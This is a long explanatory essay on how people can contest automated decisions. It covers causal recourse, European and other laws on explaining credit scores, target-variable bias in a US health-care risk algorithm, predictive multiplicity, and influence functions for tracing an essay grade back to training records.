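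Amir-Hossein Karimi, Bernhard Schölkopf and Isabel Valera made this argument in *Algorithmic Recourse* (2021). Recourse means an action that would get a person a better decision. Their example is a loan applicant with a salary of $75,000 and savings of $25,000. The bank accepts her only if her salary plus five times her savings reaches $225,000. The nearest counterfactuals are a salary of $100,000 or savings of $30,000. But if people save 30% of any raise, a salary of $85,000 is enough, because it brings her savings to $28,000.

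They therefore replace the search for the nearest row with a search for the cheapest action:

$$\min_{A}\;\text{cost}(A)\quad\text{such that}\quad f\bigl(x^{A}\bigr)=\text{accept}$$

A is the set of features the person changes, with their new values, and x^A is her row after those changes have affected her other features. To find x^A, the software first works out the background factors that, together with the causal equations, produced her present row. It then sets the features in A to their new values and recalculates the features that depend on them. This requires a structural causal model of her circumstances, which can be used to answer questions at the highest of Pearl's three levels.

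A bank will hardly ever know the true equations. In *Algorithmic Recourse under Imperfect Causal Knowledge* (2020), Karimi, Julius von Kügelgen and their colleagues proved that nobody can guarantee that an action will work without them. They propose recommending actions that work with high probability, given the uncertainty about the equations. For the applicant above, even a rough graph with an arrow from "changes employer" to "years in the job" would have prevented the mistake.

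Advice can also fail because the model changes while the person is following it. SCHUFA, Germany's largest credit agency, changed its scoring method on 17 March 2026, according to *The 2026 SCHUFA score reforms and implications for financial services firms* (Huertas, 2026). People could not have relied on a counterfactual calculated with the old method to judge their chances under the new one.

Counterfactuals can still help CK contest the decision, as the Court wanted her to be able to do, and the most useful one may be a change she could never make. The expert in her case mentioned date of birth, address and sex among the data that might have gone into her score. If a different sex would have got her the contract, she could not act on that, but it would be a strong basis for a complaint. Wachter and her colleagues found an example when they tested their method on a model that predicted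 American law students' grades. For one student, the counterfactual combined a different admission test score with a change of race to "white". Software for recourse normally leaves out features that people cannot change, so the company should not rely on it alone to answer someone who wants to contest a decision.

### Which questions the company has to answer

After the judgment, Dun & Bradstreet must answer at least part of the causal question. If it uses the Court's suggestion, it has to run its model on altered versions of CK's data and tell her how the output changes. A credit agency produces the score, but its customer may decide what score is high enough. In that case, the agency can tell CK how her score would have changed, but only the phone operator knows whether the new score would have got her the contract. Because the "result" in the judgment can be the credit profile itself,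 the agency can probably meet its duty without telling CK why she could not have the phone contract, which was her original question.

The agency also has to answer part of the representation question, since CK must be able to understand which of her personal data it used. Other parts of Article 15 entitle her to see the data and, if the agency got them elsewhere, any available information about their source, so she can discover that an entry is wrong. But the Court did not require the agency to justify its choice of features. heise online's *Bonitätsscoring ohne Anhaltspunkte* (2026) reports that the Austrian Supreme Court has allowed companies to score people without any real information about how they pay their bills. *Oberster Gerichtshof*, published by the Austrian privacy group noyb, reports that the same court found that the credit agency CRIF had broken the law by collecting data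 from address publishers, which had gathered them for another purpose. Someone in Austria can therefore learn that a score depends on her age and address, and even that the agency should not have had the address, without learning why either would indicate anything about her.

It is less clear whether this right covers the statistical question. "Principles" could include what the score predicts, how the company defined a default when it built the score, and why a pattern among other customers is a reason to refuse this one. The Court gave no sign that it meant any of this. It was interpreting a right to know how a company used "the personal data concerning that person", and the choice of a loss function does not concern her in particular.

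The same wording makes it hard to get an answer to the data-set question, because the records that shaped the score belong mostly to other people. The expert's 25 comparable profiles would have given CK some evidence on the correlational question. Richard de la Tour thought anonymised examples might help her, but that the company did not normally have to hand over other people's data. Under the judgment, a court or authority sees such data first if an explanation would require them.

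### What courts have decided since

In April 2025 a German regional court answered the question about weights that the Court of Justice had left open. LG Bayreuth's *Endurteil v. 29.04.2025* (2025) requires the explanation to cover which data affect the score, in what way and with what weight. A general account of how the agency calculates scores is not enough, and the court did not accept trade secrecy as a reason to refuse.

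Germany's Federal Court of Justice considered the matter on 21 October 2026, in four cases against SCHUFA. *SCHUFA loses blanket trade secret defence at Germany's top civil court* (Rijo, 2026) describes the written judgments. SCHUFA estimates how likely a person is to pay by comparing them with groups of people who had similar data in the past. It sorts the data into types, such as past defaults, recent credit applications and length of credit history. In 2023 it sent each claimant a letter with their scores and a risk rating for each type of data.

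SCHUFA won all four appeals, and the cases went back to a court in Dresden. But the judges decided that if a score was decisive in a refusal, SCHUFA must explain how it rated each type of data and how it weighed the ratings against each other. It can't withhold this explanation just by calling its method a business secret.

Weights and counterfactuals are different answers to the causal question. The applicant in the example above could work out every counterfactual if she had all the weights, her own data and the pass mark, but she could not work out the weights from a single counterfactual. Weights for whole types of data are less useful than individual weights. If SCHUFA told someone that recent credit activity counts for a fifth of her score, she still would not know whether one fewer credit card application would have changed the result.

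The German judges also had to address an earlier causal question, whether the score led to the refusal at all. In 2023 the Court of Justice had decided that a score is itself an automated decision if the company that receives it "draws strongly" on it. Customers then had to show that a bank had done so, without being able to see its files. Hubrig (2026), in *Transparenz erst, wenn es wehtut*, explains how the Federal Court of Justice eased the burden. If SCHUFA sends a score and a refusal follows immediately, courts presume that the score was the trigger. Hubrig compares this to lightning and thunder. The timing is weak evidence of a cause, because the bank may have refused for a reason of its own just after receiving the score. But the presumption makes sense as a rule about who has to produce the evidence, because only the bank can see how it decided.

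Hubrig complains that people have no right to learn how SCHUFA weighs their data until a score has done them concrete harm. Rijo adds that the judges doubted whether the right covers the "base score", which SCHUFA calculates only for consumers themselves. Austria's Supreme Administrative Court, the Verwaltungsgerichtshof (2026), ruled similarly in June. A mail-order company had looked up a man's score in 2019, and he later asked the agency to explain it. A lower court had ruled in his favour because such scores can be decisive. The higher court set that ruling aside because nobody had established that there was a particular decision about him or what effect it had.

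In Bromberger's terms, both courts require the question "why did they refuse me?" to have a true presupposition, namely that a refusal took place. That is reasonable for this question, but "why is my score 60 and not 90?" has a true presupposition as soon as the score exists. Someone who gets an answer in time might correct a mistake before she loses a flat because of it. She can still ask to see her data under the rest of Article 15, which would reveal a wrong entry but not whether a correct entry counts against her for no good reason.

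German law changed again after these rulings, when Section 37a of the Federal Data Protection Act took effect on 20 November 2026. In its report *Der neue SCHUFA-Score* (2026), the federation of German consumer organisations (vzbv) calls the section the first comprehensive legal basis for scoring and expects it to make the transparency requirements more specific.

### What other laws ask for

The EU's new Consumer Credit Directive has also applied since 20 November 2026. If a lender checks someone's creditworthiness automatically, Article 18 entitles the person to a clear explanation of the check, including the logic and risks of the automated processing and its effect on the decision. In a comment on the German law implementing the directive, the Hamburg research institute iff (2026) says that the new duty to check creditworthiness places more emphasis on automated processes. The directive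 does not count an ordinary phone tariff paid monthly as credit, so it would not have helped CK.

Article 86 of the EU's AI Act might have given the applicant a right to ask the phone operator to explain the AI system's role and the main elements of the decision. It covers decisions that an organisation bases on the output of certain high-risk AI systems, including those that assess creditworthiness, even if the decision is not fully automated. Article 86 was due to apply from 2 August 2026, but an amendment passed in July postponed the main duties for these systems to 2 December 2027. The article is in a different chapter from those duties, but it depends on the postponed rules about which systems are high-risk, so people probably can't rely on it before then. It also applies only where other EU law does not already provide the same right.

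American lenders have had to give reasons for much longer. Under Regulation B, which implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, a lender that refuses credit must give the specific principal reasons or tell the applicant how to get them. It can't just say that she failed to reach a qualifying score. However, the official commentary lets a lender write "length of residence" without adding that hers was too short. It also requires a lender to disclose a factor such as the age of a car, even if the applicant can't see what it has to do with creditworthiness. She learns which factors led the model to refuse her, but she has no right to be told why anyone thought them relevant.

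The commentary describes two ways to find the principal reasons in a scoring system. The lender can look for the factors on which the applicant scored furthest below the average for people who only just passed, or furthest below the average for all applicants. Suppose that, in the earlier example, people who only just passed averaged 28 points for income and 9 for years in the job, while all applicants averaged 25 and 10. The refused applicant has 24 and 6. She is 4 points below those who only just passed on income and 3 below on years in the job, so income comes first. Against all applicants, she is 1 point below on income and 4 below on years in the job, so years in the job comes first. As with Shapley values, the answer depends on the comparison group, and the lender may choose either.

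A second American law, the Fair Credit Reporting Act, applies when a company turns someone down because of information from a credit agency. The company must name the agency. If it used a credit score, it must also disclose the score and, in most cases, up to four key factors that lowered it, in order of importance. The law covers more than loans, so an American phone company that refused CK for the same reason would have had to send her a notice without being asked.

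France has more detailed rules, but only for public authorities. An authority that bases a decision about someone on an algorithm must say so. If the person asks, it must tell her how much the algorithm contributed to the decision and in what way, which data it processed and where they came from, which parameters it applied to her and, where appropriate, their weights, and what operations it carried out. Legally protected secrets are exempt. In 2018 the Constitutional Council added that an authority must be able to explain in detail how the algorithm worked in her case. The authority may not base a decision solely on an algorithm that can revise its own rules without the authority's control and approval.

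Canada's Directive on Automated Decision-Making requires federal departments to explain the system's role, the criteria and operations, the output, and the main factors behind the decision. Since a 2023 revision, the explanation must also cover the training data and the client's own data, including their source and how the department collected them. How and when the client gets the explanation depends on how serious the department expects the system's effects to be.

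| Rule | What the person can learn | Data sources | Weights | Training data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 15 | The procedure and principles applied to her data | Yes | Yes, according to German courts | No |
| Consumer Credit Directive, Article 18 | The logic and risks of an automated credit check, and its effect | Not specified | Not specified | No |
| AI Act, Article 86 | The system's role and the main elements of the decision | Not specified | Not specified | No |
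| United States, refused credit | The principal reasons or key factors | The credit agency's name | Order of importance only, for credit scores | No |
| France, public authorities | The data, parameters and operations in her case | Yes | Yes, where appropriate | No |
| Canada, federal departments | The criteria, operations, output and principal factors | Yes | Not specified | Yes, in general terms |

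All six rules deal with the causal question in some form, although the American notices need only name the factors. The French and Canadian rules go furthest on the representation question, because a person who knows where each item came from can ask whether it describes her properly. Only Canada's directive mentions training data, and a general description of that data would not be enough for her to contest a decision through its training records, because it would not show which records influenced her result.

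No rule in the table clearly requires anyone to tell the person why the system predicts one thing and not another. The AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to keep a technical file for regulators. This file would help, and it also covers where the training data came from and how the providers selected them. But Article 86 does not entitle the affected person to see that file.

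## A patient left out of a care programme: what the algorithm was built to predict

A company can disclose every feature and weight in its model without explaining why it built the model to predict one outcome rather than another. In a widely used American health care algorithm, the choice of outcome was the reason many sick patients missed out on extra help.

Hospitals and insurers in the United States run "high-risk care management" programmes, which give patients with complicated illnesses dedicated nurses and extra appointments. Places are expensive, so an algorithm ranks the patients. By industry estimates, health systems apply such algorithms to about 200 million people a year. In *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (2019), Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues studied one used at a large academic hospital. They had its inputs, scores and target variable, which outsiders rarely get.

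The sample consisted of 6,079 patients who described themselves as black and 43,539 who described themselves as white, from 2013 to 2015. The algorithm used a year of each patient's insurance claims, including age, sex, diagnoses, procedures, drugs and costs, but not race. The hospital automatically put forward patients with scores above the 97th percentile for the programme, and asked doctors to consider it for patients with scores above the 55th.

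At the 97th percentile, black patients had 4.8 active chronic conditions on average and white patients had 3.8. Black patients also had more severe high blood pressure, diabetes, kidney failure and anaemia than white patients with the same score. To measure how this affected places in the programme, the researchers replaced healthier white patients above the cut-off with sicker black patients below it, until the patients at the margin were equally ill. This raised the share of black patients among those put forward automatically from 17.7% to 46.5%.

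The second figure comes from a simulation that used the illnesses patients turned out to have, information no algorithm could have in advance. The simulation also never moved a sick white patient up from below the line. The figure therefore doesn't forecast what a better algorithm would achieve.

### Why a list of features could not explain it

The algorithm was built to predict the total cost of a patient's care in the following year, and it did so about equally well for black and white patients. At the median score, care cost $5,147 for black patients and $4,995 for white patients. In the top 5% of scores, the figures were $35,541 and $34,059. But among patients with the same number of chronic illnesses, care for black patients cost $1,801 less a year, although all the patients had insurance. Obermeyer and colleagues suggest that poorer patients find it harder to get to a doctor or take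 time off work, and that distrust and doctors' biases also reduce the care black patients receive.

The researchers' test for bias compares people with the same score:

$$E[Y\mid R,\text{black}]=E[Y\mid R,\text{white}]$$

R is the score, Y is an outcome, and E means the average. The two sides are nearly equal when Y is cost, but not when Y is the number of illnesses. The scores are the same in both cases, so an auditor who tested them only against cost would have found nothing wrong.

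Suppose a black patient with five chronic conditions scores at the 95th percentile and asks why she was not put forward for the programme. The hospital could list the features that lowered her score, such as modest bills last year and few visits to specialists. It could truthfully add that higher bills would have put her above the cutoff. Her record is accurate, and the model's weights are good for predicting cost. But the list would mislead her if she thought the score measured how ill she is. She could not work out from the features that the model predicts cost, because last year's bills would also help to predict illness.

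Obermeyer and colleagues tested how much the target mattered by training three new models on the same features, changing only the target. The table shows the 3% of patients each model ranked highest among those whose records were kept out of training. Avoidable costs are those from emergency visits and hospital stays.

| Target variable | Share of all costs | Share of avoidable costs | Share of active chronic conditions | Black patients in the group |
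|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 16.5% | 18.7% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Avoidable cost | 14.2% | 21.5% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
| Active chronic conditions | 12.1% | 18.2% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

Each model did best on its own target, but none did badly on the others. The share of black patients in the group nearly doubled from the first model to the last. Because the group is the same size each time, at least one place in eight must have gone to a different person.

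The number of illnesses is also an imperfect target, because it depends partly on diagnoses, and someone who seldom sees a doctor has fewer chances to be diagnosed. The last model may therefore still underestimate the health needs of patients with poor access to care.

### What happened next

The algorithm's manufacturer repeated the analysis on 3.7 million insured patients and confirmed the result. At the same scores, black patients in its data had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than white patients. The manufacturer and the researchers then replaced the cost target with an index that combined cost and health, without changing the features or the training process. The excess fell by 84%, to 7,758. The 2019 paper describes plans to build such improvements into a later version.

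Doctors had corrected only a little of the problem. Black patients made up 19.2% of those who enrolled, compared with 18.3% if the hospital had chosen at random among people with similar scores. Choosing the patients with the worst predicted health at each score would have raised the share to 26.9%.

Later work has turned the finding into a routine check. *A bias evaluation checklist for predictive models and its pilot application* includes a question about whether the target is a suitable stand-in for patients' needs. *Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink* uses the same programme to study the choice of risk factors. That choice matters more when the target is flawed. For example, including the number of specialist visits may improve a forecast of cost because it reflects access to care, but for the same reason it may make the score a worse guide to need.

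In *Multi-Target Multiplicity* (2023), Watson-Daniels, Barocas and colleagues used an artificial dataset, released by Obermeyer and colleagues, that imitates the hospital's records. They combined predictions of total cost, avoidable cost and chronic illness into one score and looked for the weights that would select the most black patients. The best combination gave 95% of the weight to illness and 5% to total cost. When they tried all possible weights to choose the top 10% of patients, a little over half of those selected were the same every time, and whether the others were selected depended on the weights.

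### Testing the other choices

The statistical question covers several choices, including the target variable. Anyone with the training records can test each choice by changing it alone and scoring the patient again.

| Choice | What it determines | A test |
|---|---|---|
| Target variable | What the score forecasts | Retrain on chronic conditions instead of cost |
| Loss function | Which errors count most in training | Retrain with absolute instead of squared error |
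| Regularisation | How strongly training pulls weights towards zero | Retrain with half the penalty, then with double |
| Model family | Which patterns the formula can express | Replace a linear formula with decision trees and retrain |
| Threshold | How high a score a patient needs | Move the cut-off, with no retraining |
| Random seed | The starting weights and the order of the records | Retrain many times with different seeds |

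The loss function can change the order of patients as well as their scores. Suppose nine in ten patients like Ann will cost $2,000 next year and one in ten will cost $200,000, while every patient like Ben will cost $15,000. As with Nora, a model trained with squared error predicts the mean for Ann, $21,800, and ranks her above Ben. With absolute error, it predicts the median, $2,000, and ranks her below him. Medical bills are often this uneven, so a programme for people at risk of a rare disaster would choose different patients from one for people with steady, expensive illnesses.

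Regularisation, the kind of penalty that could have pulled Nora's prediction towards the overall mean, affects people with rare conditions most. Suppose n patients in the records have a certain disease, and each costs an average of m dollars more than similar patients without it. If training adds a penalty of k times the squared weight to the squared error, the weight for the disease becomes

$$w=\frac{n\,m}{n+k}$$

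With k = 10 and an extra cost of $30,000, a disease with 2,000 patients keeps a weight of about $29,850, while one with 20 patients gets $20,000. Someone with the rarer disease could miss the cut-off because the records included few people like her, even though the average for those people was correct.

Singh and Castillo (2026), in *Model Multiplicity and Predictive Arbitrariness in Recidivism Risk Assessment*, provide some evidence on the model family. They trained new models for RisCanvi, a tool that Catalan prisons have used since 2009 to estimate whether inmates will reoffend, and compared boosted decision trees with simple scoring systems that add up whole-number points. Balanced accuracy, the average of the accuracy for reoffenders and for everyone else, was 70.7% for the trees and 70.0% for the scoring systems. But the models' error rates imply that the trees predicted reoffending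 for about 59% of the people released in 2019 and the scoring systems for about 55%. The two types of model therefore gave different predictions for at least 4% of those people.

RisCanvi's target also differs from the one used in most analyses of COMPAS. RisCanvi counts someone as reoffending only if they return to prison to serve a new sentence, while many tools count new arrests. Singh and Castillo object to using arrests because unequal arrest rates, already a difficulty in the COMPAS debate, can bias the target. Using arrests to stand for reoffending raises the same kind of problem as using cost to stand for illness.

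### When equally accurate models disagree

Even after an analyst has fixed the target, the loss function and the features, many models may fit the records about equally well. Researchers call the collection of them the Rashomon set, after Akira Kurosawa's film in which witnesses give conflicting accounts of a crime. If h₀ is the best model found, L is the average loss and ε is a small tolerance, the set is

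$$\mathcal{R}_\varepsilon=\{h : L(h)\le L(h_0)+\varepsilon\}$$

Predictive multiplicity means that models in this set make different predictions for the same person. One measure of it, called ambiguity, is the share of people for whom at least one model in the set disagrees with h₀. Another, self-consistency, is the probability that two models drawn at random from the set agree about a given person. If r of K models say yes and the rest say no, it equals

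$$1-\frac{r(K-r)}{K(K-1)/2}$$

The two measures can differ greatly. If 77 of 78 models reject someone, that person's self-consistency is 97%, but they may count as fully affected under ambiguity. If the models split evenly, self-consistency falls to 49%.

Singh and Castillo collected 78 scoring systems for RisCanvi that had similar accuracy and similar gaps in error rates between groups. On average, two of these systems gave the same prediction for 91% of people. But for about 30% of people, some systems predicted high risk and others low risk. Most of these people were close to the cut-off. The true share could be higher, because the researchers' search could not cover every suitable system, and one they missed might give a different result for someone on whom all 78 agree.

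In medical imaging, the random seed alone can have a large effect on diagnoses. Lockfisch, Schwethelm and colleagues (2025), in *On Arbitrary Predictions from Equally Valid Models*, trained sets of 50 neural networks that differed only in the random starting weights of their last layer. The share of images that received more than one diagnosis within a set ranged from 1.2%, for one type of network on blood cells, to 50%, for another type on breast ultrasound. In the main experiments, nearly all the networks had an accuracy statistically indistinguishable from that of the best network in their set.

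That does not show that the networks were equally good. In one set of ultrasound networks, measured accuracy differed by up to 16 percentage points, and a larger test might have shown that some were worse. Multiplicity also fell when Lockfisch and colleagues used larger, more accurate networks. So some of the disagreement comes from weak models, and better ones may remove it.

For the care programme, Watson-Daniels and colleagues found that changing the weights on the three targets could change whether nearly 5% of patients were selected. Switching between models that predicted a single target about equally well could change the outcome for between 1% and just over 2%. These percentages are low partly because most patients are healthy enough that no model would select them. The comparison suggests that a patient who wants to know why she was left out should ask about the choice of target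 before asking about the random seed used to train the model.

In *Allocation Multiplicity* (2025), Jain, Wang and colleagues used the same artificial dataset but varied the features, the training records, their order and the weights. They counted a patient as qualified if the patient would have at least a certain number of chronic illnesses the next year. Two near-equal models gave a patient the same result about 95% of the time.

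### What it means that "the model" had a reason

Suppose several models are about equally accurate, but only half of them would have selected a patient. The hospital can still correctly list the features that lowered her score in the model it used. But neither that list nor the models' accuracy explains why the hospital used that model instead of one that would have selected her. *Resolving Predictive Multiplicity for the Rashomon Set* (2026) repeats an earlier description of this as a "crisis of justifiability" and discusses ways to adjust models so that they agree more closely.

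Even if every model rejects her, the reasons may differ, as they could between models that fit Nora's records equally well. The 78 systems for RisCanvi made mostly the same predictions but gave very different weights to the same features. Anyone who says that "the model" gave her age a lot of weight should check whether the other models did too.

Some researchers call a decision arbitrary if an equally good model would have reversed it. Jain and colleagues reject this usage. They prefer to call a model arbitrary only if it fails to serve the decision-maker's purposes, and every model in the Rashomon set serves them. Their definition is fair to the hospital, which has to use some model, but it gives the patient no reason why she should be the one to lose out. Jain and colleagues accept that relying on a single model may be unfair to her on other grounds.

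When the models disagree, an institution could leave the case to human experts, as Lockfisch and colleagues suggest. *Using predictive multiplicity to measure individual performance within the AI Act* (2026) proposes treating the amount of disagreement about a person as a measure of how well the system performs for that person, which an auditor might be able to check. Singh and Castillo would give each prisoner the lowest score from any of the 78 systems, on the principle that doubt should favour the accused. Compared with their ordinary scoring systems, this cut the share of non-reoffenders wrongly rated as high risk from 43% to 28%. It also increased the risk to the public by raising the share of reoffenders whom the system missed from 17% to 31%.

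### Is this an answer about her?

A hospital might object that "the algorithm predicts cost" is a fact about the algorithm, not the patient. That is equally true of everyone the algorithm selected, so it doesn't seem to explain why she was left out and they were not.

For some patients the objection is correct, and retraining shows which ones. The hospital can keep the same records, features and number of places, change only the target from cost to illness, and see whether this patient gets a place. It should repeat the training with many seeds under each target, or it might mistake a random change for an effect of the target. Three invented patients show how the results could differ:

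| Patient | Selected by models predicting cost | Selected by models predicting illness |
|---|---|---|
| Five conditions, low bills | 1 of 50 | 46 of 50 |
| One mild condition, low bills | 0 of 50 | 0 of 50 |
| Four conditions, average bills | 24 of 50 | 27 of 50 |

The first patient missed out because the algorithm predicted cost. That is as much a fact about her case as her medical bills are, since the bills mattered only because cost was the target. The second patient would have missed out under either target, so telling her what the target was would be accurate but would not explain her result. For the third, the target made little difference, and the result depended mostly on the seed.

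Kasirzadeh wrote in 2021 that if the designers had chosen different mathematical assumptions, the algorithm would have produced a different decision. The studies of multiplicity suggest that this is true for some people but not for many others. A design explanation therefore needs the same check as a claim about a feature, which is to change the assumption or feature and see whether the person's result changes.

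The test also needs a limit on which alternatives count, since an arbitrary enough target could reverse anyone's result. For seeds, penalties and model families, the limit can be that the new model is about as accurate as the old one. This does not work for targets, because a model of cost and a model of illness have different standards of accuracy. The choice between them depends on what the programme is for, which the patient and the hospital could debate without discussing the model's weights. Obermeyer and colleagues accept that predicting cost was reasonable, since saving money was one of the aims. They also point out that such programmes mainly prevent sudden deterioration and do not reduce costs overall, which is a good argument for a different target.

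Agreement between models also doesn't show that a decision was right. Watson-Daniels and colleagues consider a decision strongly justified if every acceptable model gives the person the same result. But almost every model that predicts cost rejects the first patient in the table, and adding more such models would only make her rejection look better supported. In the simulations by Jain and colleagues, between 10% and 30% of qualified patients, depending on the method, got no place from any of the near-equal models. Those models already predicted illness, so switching from cost to illness would not have been enough to help these patients.

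## A low essay grade: which training records decided it

Someone who suspects that certain training records led to a decision can test this by removing them, retraining the model and seeing whether the decision changes. Yang, Jain and Wallace (2023), in *How Many and Which Training Points Would Need to be Removed*, proposed this as a way to contest a decision. Their example is a student who gets a poor grade from an automated essay grader, a kind of system they doubt schools should use. If her grade would have been higher without a few of the training essays, and she can show that those essays were graded wrongly or have no bearing on hers, she has an argument for changing her grade.

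Removing records one at a time was easy with Nora's ten former employees. Yang and colleagues trained an essay grader on 11,678 essays, and removing each possible pair in turn would mean training about 68 million models.

### How to estimate the effect of a record without retraining

They were looking for the smallest set of records whose removal flips the prediction:

$$S_t=\arg\min_{S\subseteq Z}|S|\quad\text{such that}\quad \hat y_{Z\setminus S}(x_t)\neq\hat y_{Z}(x_t)$$

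Z is the training set, x_t is the student's essay, and ŷ_Z(x_t) is the grade that a model trained on Z gives it. The search for the training records that decided this grade used influence functions, which statisticians developed in the 1970s and Pang Wei Koh and Percy Liang brought into machine learning in 2017.

The derivation, which Zhu and Cangelosi (2025) review in *Revisiting Data Attribution for Influence Functions*, begins by giving one record z a little extra weight, ε. Training then chooses the model's weights θ to minimise

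$$\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}L(z_i,\theta)+\epsilon L(z,\theta)$$

where L is the loss on one record and n is the number of records. Setting ε to −1/n removes z altogether.

The next step is to see how the model's weights move. The gradient, ∇L(z, θ), lists how fast the loss on z changes as each weight changes. The Hessian, H, is a table of second derivatives that measures how sharply the average loss curves around its minimum. At the minimum, the slopes of the total loss are all zero, and they must still be zero after a small change in ε. Differentiating that condition gives

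$$\frac{d\hat\theta}{d\epsilon}=-H^{-1}\nabla L(z,\hat\theta)$$

A record with a large gradient therefore moves the weights a lot, unless the loss curves steeply and holds them in place. Finally, we multiply the movement of each weight by that weight's effect on the student's predicted grade, f(x_t). With ε = −1/n, removing the record changes her prediction by about

$$\frac1n\,\nabla f(x_t)^{\top}H^{-1}\nabla L(z,\hat\theta)$$

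A toy grader shows how accurate the estimate is. It predicts points out of ten by multiplying an essay's length, in hundreds of words, by a single weight. Training it on the four essays below, with half the squared error as the loss, gives a weight of 2. A student who wrote 300 words gets 6 points but needs 7.

| Essay removed | Gradient | Her estimated grade | Her grade after retraining |
|---|---|---|---|
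| 100 words, 4 points | −2 | 5.76 | 5.75 |
| 200 words, 6 points | −4 | 5.52 | 5.43 |
| 200 words, 5 points | −2 | 5.76 | 5.71 |
| 400 words, 6 points | 8 | 6.96 | 8.67 |

For the last essay, the Hessian is 6.25 and the estimated change is ¼ × 3 × 8 ÷ 6.25 = 0.96. This estimate puts her grade just short of 7, but retraining without the essay would raise it well past 7. The formula assumes that removing an essay leaves the curvature of the loss unchanged, but the long essay accounts for almost two thirds of it. A single record among thousands rarely matters so much, but removing a large set of records can cause the same error.

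### The search and its results

Suppose the real grader gives an essay a 38% chance of deserving an A, and the threshold is 50%. The simpler of Yang and colleagues' two algorithms estimates how removing each training essay would change that chance, then sorts the essays from largest increase to smallest. If the first four removals would add 5, 4, 2 and 2 percentage points, the running total is 43%, 47%, 49% and 51%, so the algorithm returns those four essays. If the total never crosses the threshold, the algorithm returns nothing.

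The second algorithm tries to shrink the set. It updates the weights as if the set had been removed, recalculates the influence of the essays in it, and looks for a smaller set among them. It repeats these steps until it can't find a smaller set, which took 2.3 passes on average.

Yang and colleagues tested the algorithms on five tasks, using only logistic regression with a penalty on large weights. The loss in such a model has a single minimum, which the derivation requires. The input was either a count of the words in a text or a list of numbers from the language model BERT. Each cell below gives the second algorithm's figures, first for word counts and then for BERT.

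| Task | Cases where it found a set | Cases where retraining flipped the prediction | Average size of the sets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment of tweets | 99%, 90% | 91%, 68% | 177, 569 |
| Joy or sadness | 91%, 83% | 91%, 71% | 345, 327 |
| Film reviews | 78%, 79% | 78%, 72% | 151, 303 |
| Hate speech | 67%, 53% | 60%, 44% | 415, 239 |
| Essays, A or below | 12%, 9% | 11%, 8% | 134, 135 |

Many sets held only tens of training records. Yang and colleagues say that removing a set and retraining "almost always" flips the prediction, but in the tests that used tweets and BERT, the prediction didn't flip for about a quarter of the sets. A student who gets a set from this method should ask the school to retrain the model without those records before she relies on the set.

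For essays, the search failed about nine times in ten, though there may still have been a set to find. If the school removed every training essay graded below an A, the model would learn only from A's and would give almost any essay an A.

The search misses such sets partly because it adds up changes in probability as if they followed a straight line. A small change in the weights barely moves an essay's chance of an A when that chance is 1%, but moves it a lot near 50%. For an essay at 1%, the straight-line estimate overstates the distance to an A more than tenfold in log-odds, the scale on which logistic regression adds up its features. Only the top tenth of essays counted as A's, so many of the others probably had chances about that low.

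Relabelling training records affects a prediction more than removing them. Yang, Xu and Yu (2023), in *Relabeling Minimal Training Subset to Flip a Prediction*, found that relabelling fewer than 2% of the training records could always flip a prediction in models of this kind. In logistic regression, a record's gradient is its features multiplied by the model's error on it. If the model gives a training essay a 2% chance of an A and its label is "below A", the error is only 0.02, so removing the essay changes little. Relabelling it as an A moves the error to −0.98, a change 50 times as large as the one from removing it.

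### When one record is enough

Human graders gave an A to a test essay about a cyclist's adventures, but the model graded it lower. Removing one training essay, about the mood of a memoir, would have raised the model's grade to an A. Yang and colleagues suggest that the student could reasonably argue that an essay about a memoir has nothing to do with hers. They found a similar case among the film reviews, where the model wrongly classified a review as negative because of one training record, a negative review that also mentioned sex and drugs.

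The argument about relevance is weaker than it looks, because the grader learns general patterns of good writing from essays on many subjects. A training essay isn't irrelevant just because its subject is different. The memoir essay may also have deserved its grade. If an essay is close enough to the threshold, removing any one of several ordinary training records might change its grade, much as every voter on the winning side is decisive in an election won by one vote. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that several different sets of records may each flip the prediction if removed, and that this complicates a complaint. If she objected to one essay, the school could defend it by pointing to another.

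The result shows that the grade was fragile. According to Yang and colleagues, the size of the set provides information that the predicted probability doesn't, because some predictions with high probabilities still depended on few records. They did not test whether predictions with small sets are more often wrong. Even so, an essay whose grade depends on one memoir essay in the training data seems a good candidate for a second reading by a teacher.

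For the film reviews, removing the records most similar to a review changed its predicted probability less than removing the records that the method ranked as most influential. This suggests that case-based explanations, like those in the COMPAS experiment, can point to a record that had little effect on the prediction.

### This model, the average model, or the spread

Retraining a logistic regression like these on the same records always gives the same model, but retraining a neural network gives a different one with each random seed. For a neural network, "What if that essay had not been in the data?" therefore has at least three meanings: what the school's own model would have been with the same random choices, what many retrained models would do on average, or how widely their results would spread.

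Suppose a student needs a score of 50 for an A, and that scores from repeated training runs follow a bell curve.

| Training essay removed | The school's own run | Average over runs | Standard deviation | Runs that give an A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 46 | 45 | 2 | 0.6% |
| Essay P | 47 | 48 | 2 | 16% |
| Essay Q | 58 | 45 | 10 | 31% |

Essay P matters more on average, but in the school's own training run, removing essay Q would have changed her grade and removing P would not have. Removing Q has no effect on the average, but it would make her about 50 times as likely to get an A in a new run.

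Influence functions don't quite answer any of the three questions when the model is a neural network. Bae, Ng and colleagues (2022), in *If Influence Functions are the Answer, Then What is the Question?*, removed single records from several networks trained on handwritten digits and retrained them from scratch. The correlation between the estimated and actual changes in loss ranged from −0.55 to 0.45. But the estimates did closely match the solution to another problem:

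$$\arg\min_{\theta}\;\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}D\bigl(f_\theta(x_i),f_{\hat\theta}(x_i)\bigr)-\epsilon L(z,\theta)+\frac{\lambda}{2}\lVert\theta-\hat\theta\rVert^2$$

D measures how far the new predictions are from the present model's. For squared error, it is the squared difference. The middle term favors a higher loss on the removed record, and the last term keeps the weights close to their present values. The estimate therefore shows what the trained model would become if it were made worse on one record with as little change as possible to everything else. Correlations with this quantity, which Bae and colleagues call the proximal Bregman response function, were between 0.81 and 0.99, though the rank correlation fell to 0.52 for one network.

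Bae and colleagues conclude that influence functions accurately answer a different question, and that those answers still help to find mislabelled records. This is a good defence of the method for someone cleaning up a dataset, but it helps the student less, because she wants to know what would have happened if the essay had never been in the training data. *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* (2023) adopts the same reading for large language models. *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey from November 2026, still describes the original formula as performing poorly in practice.

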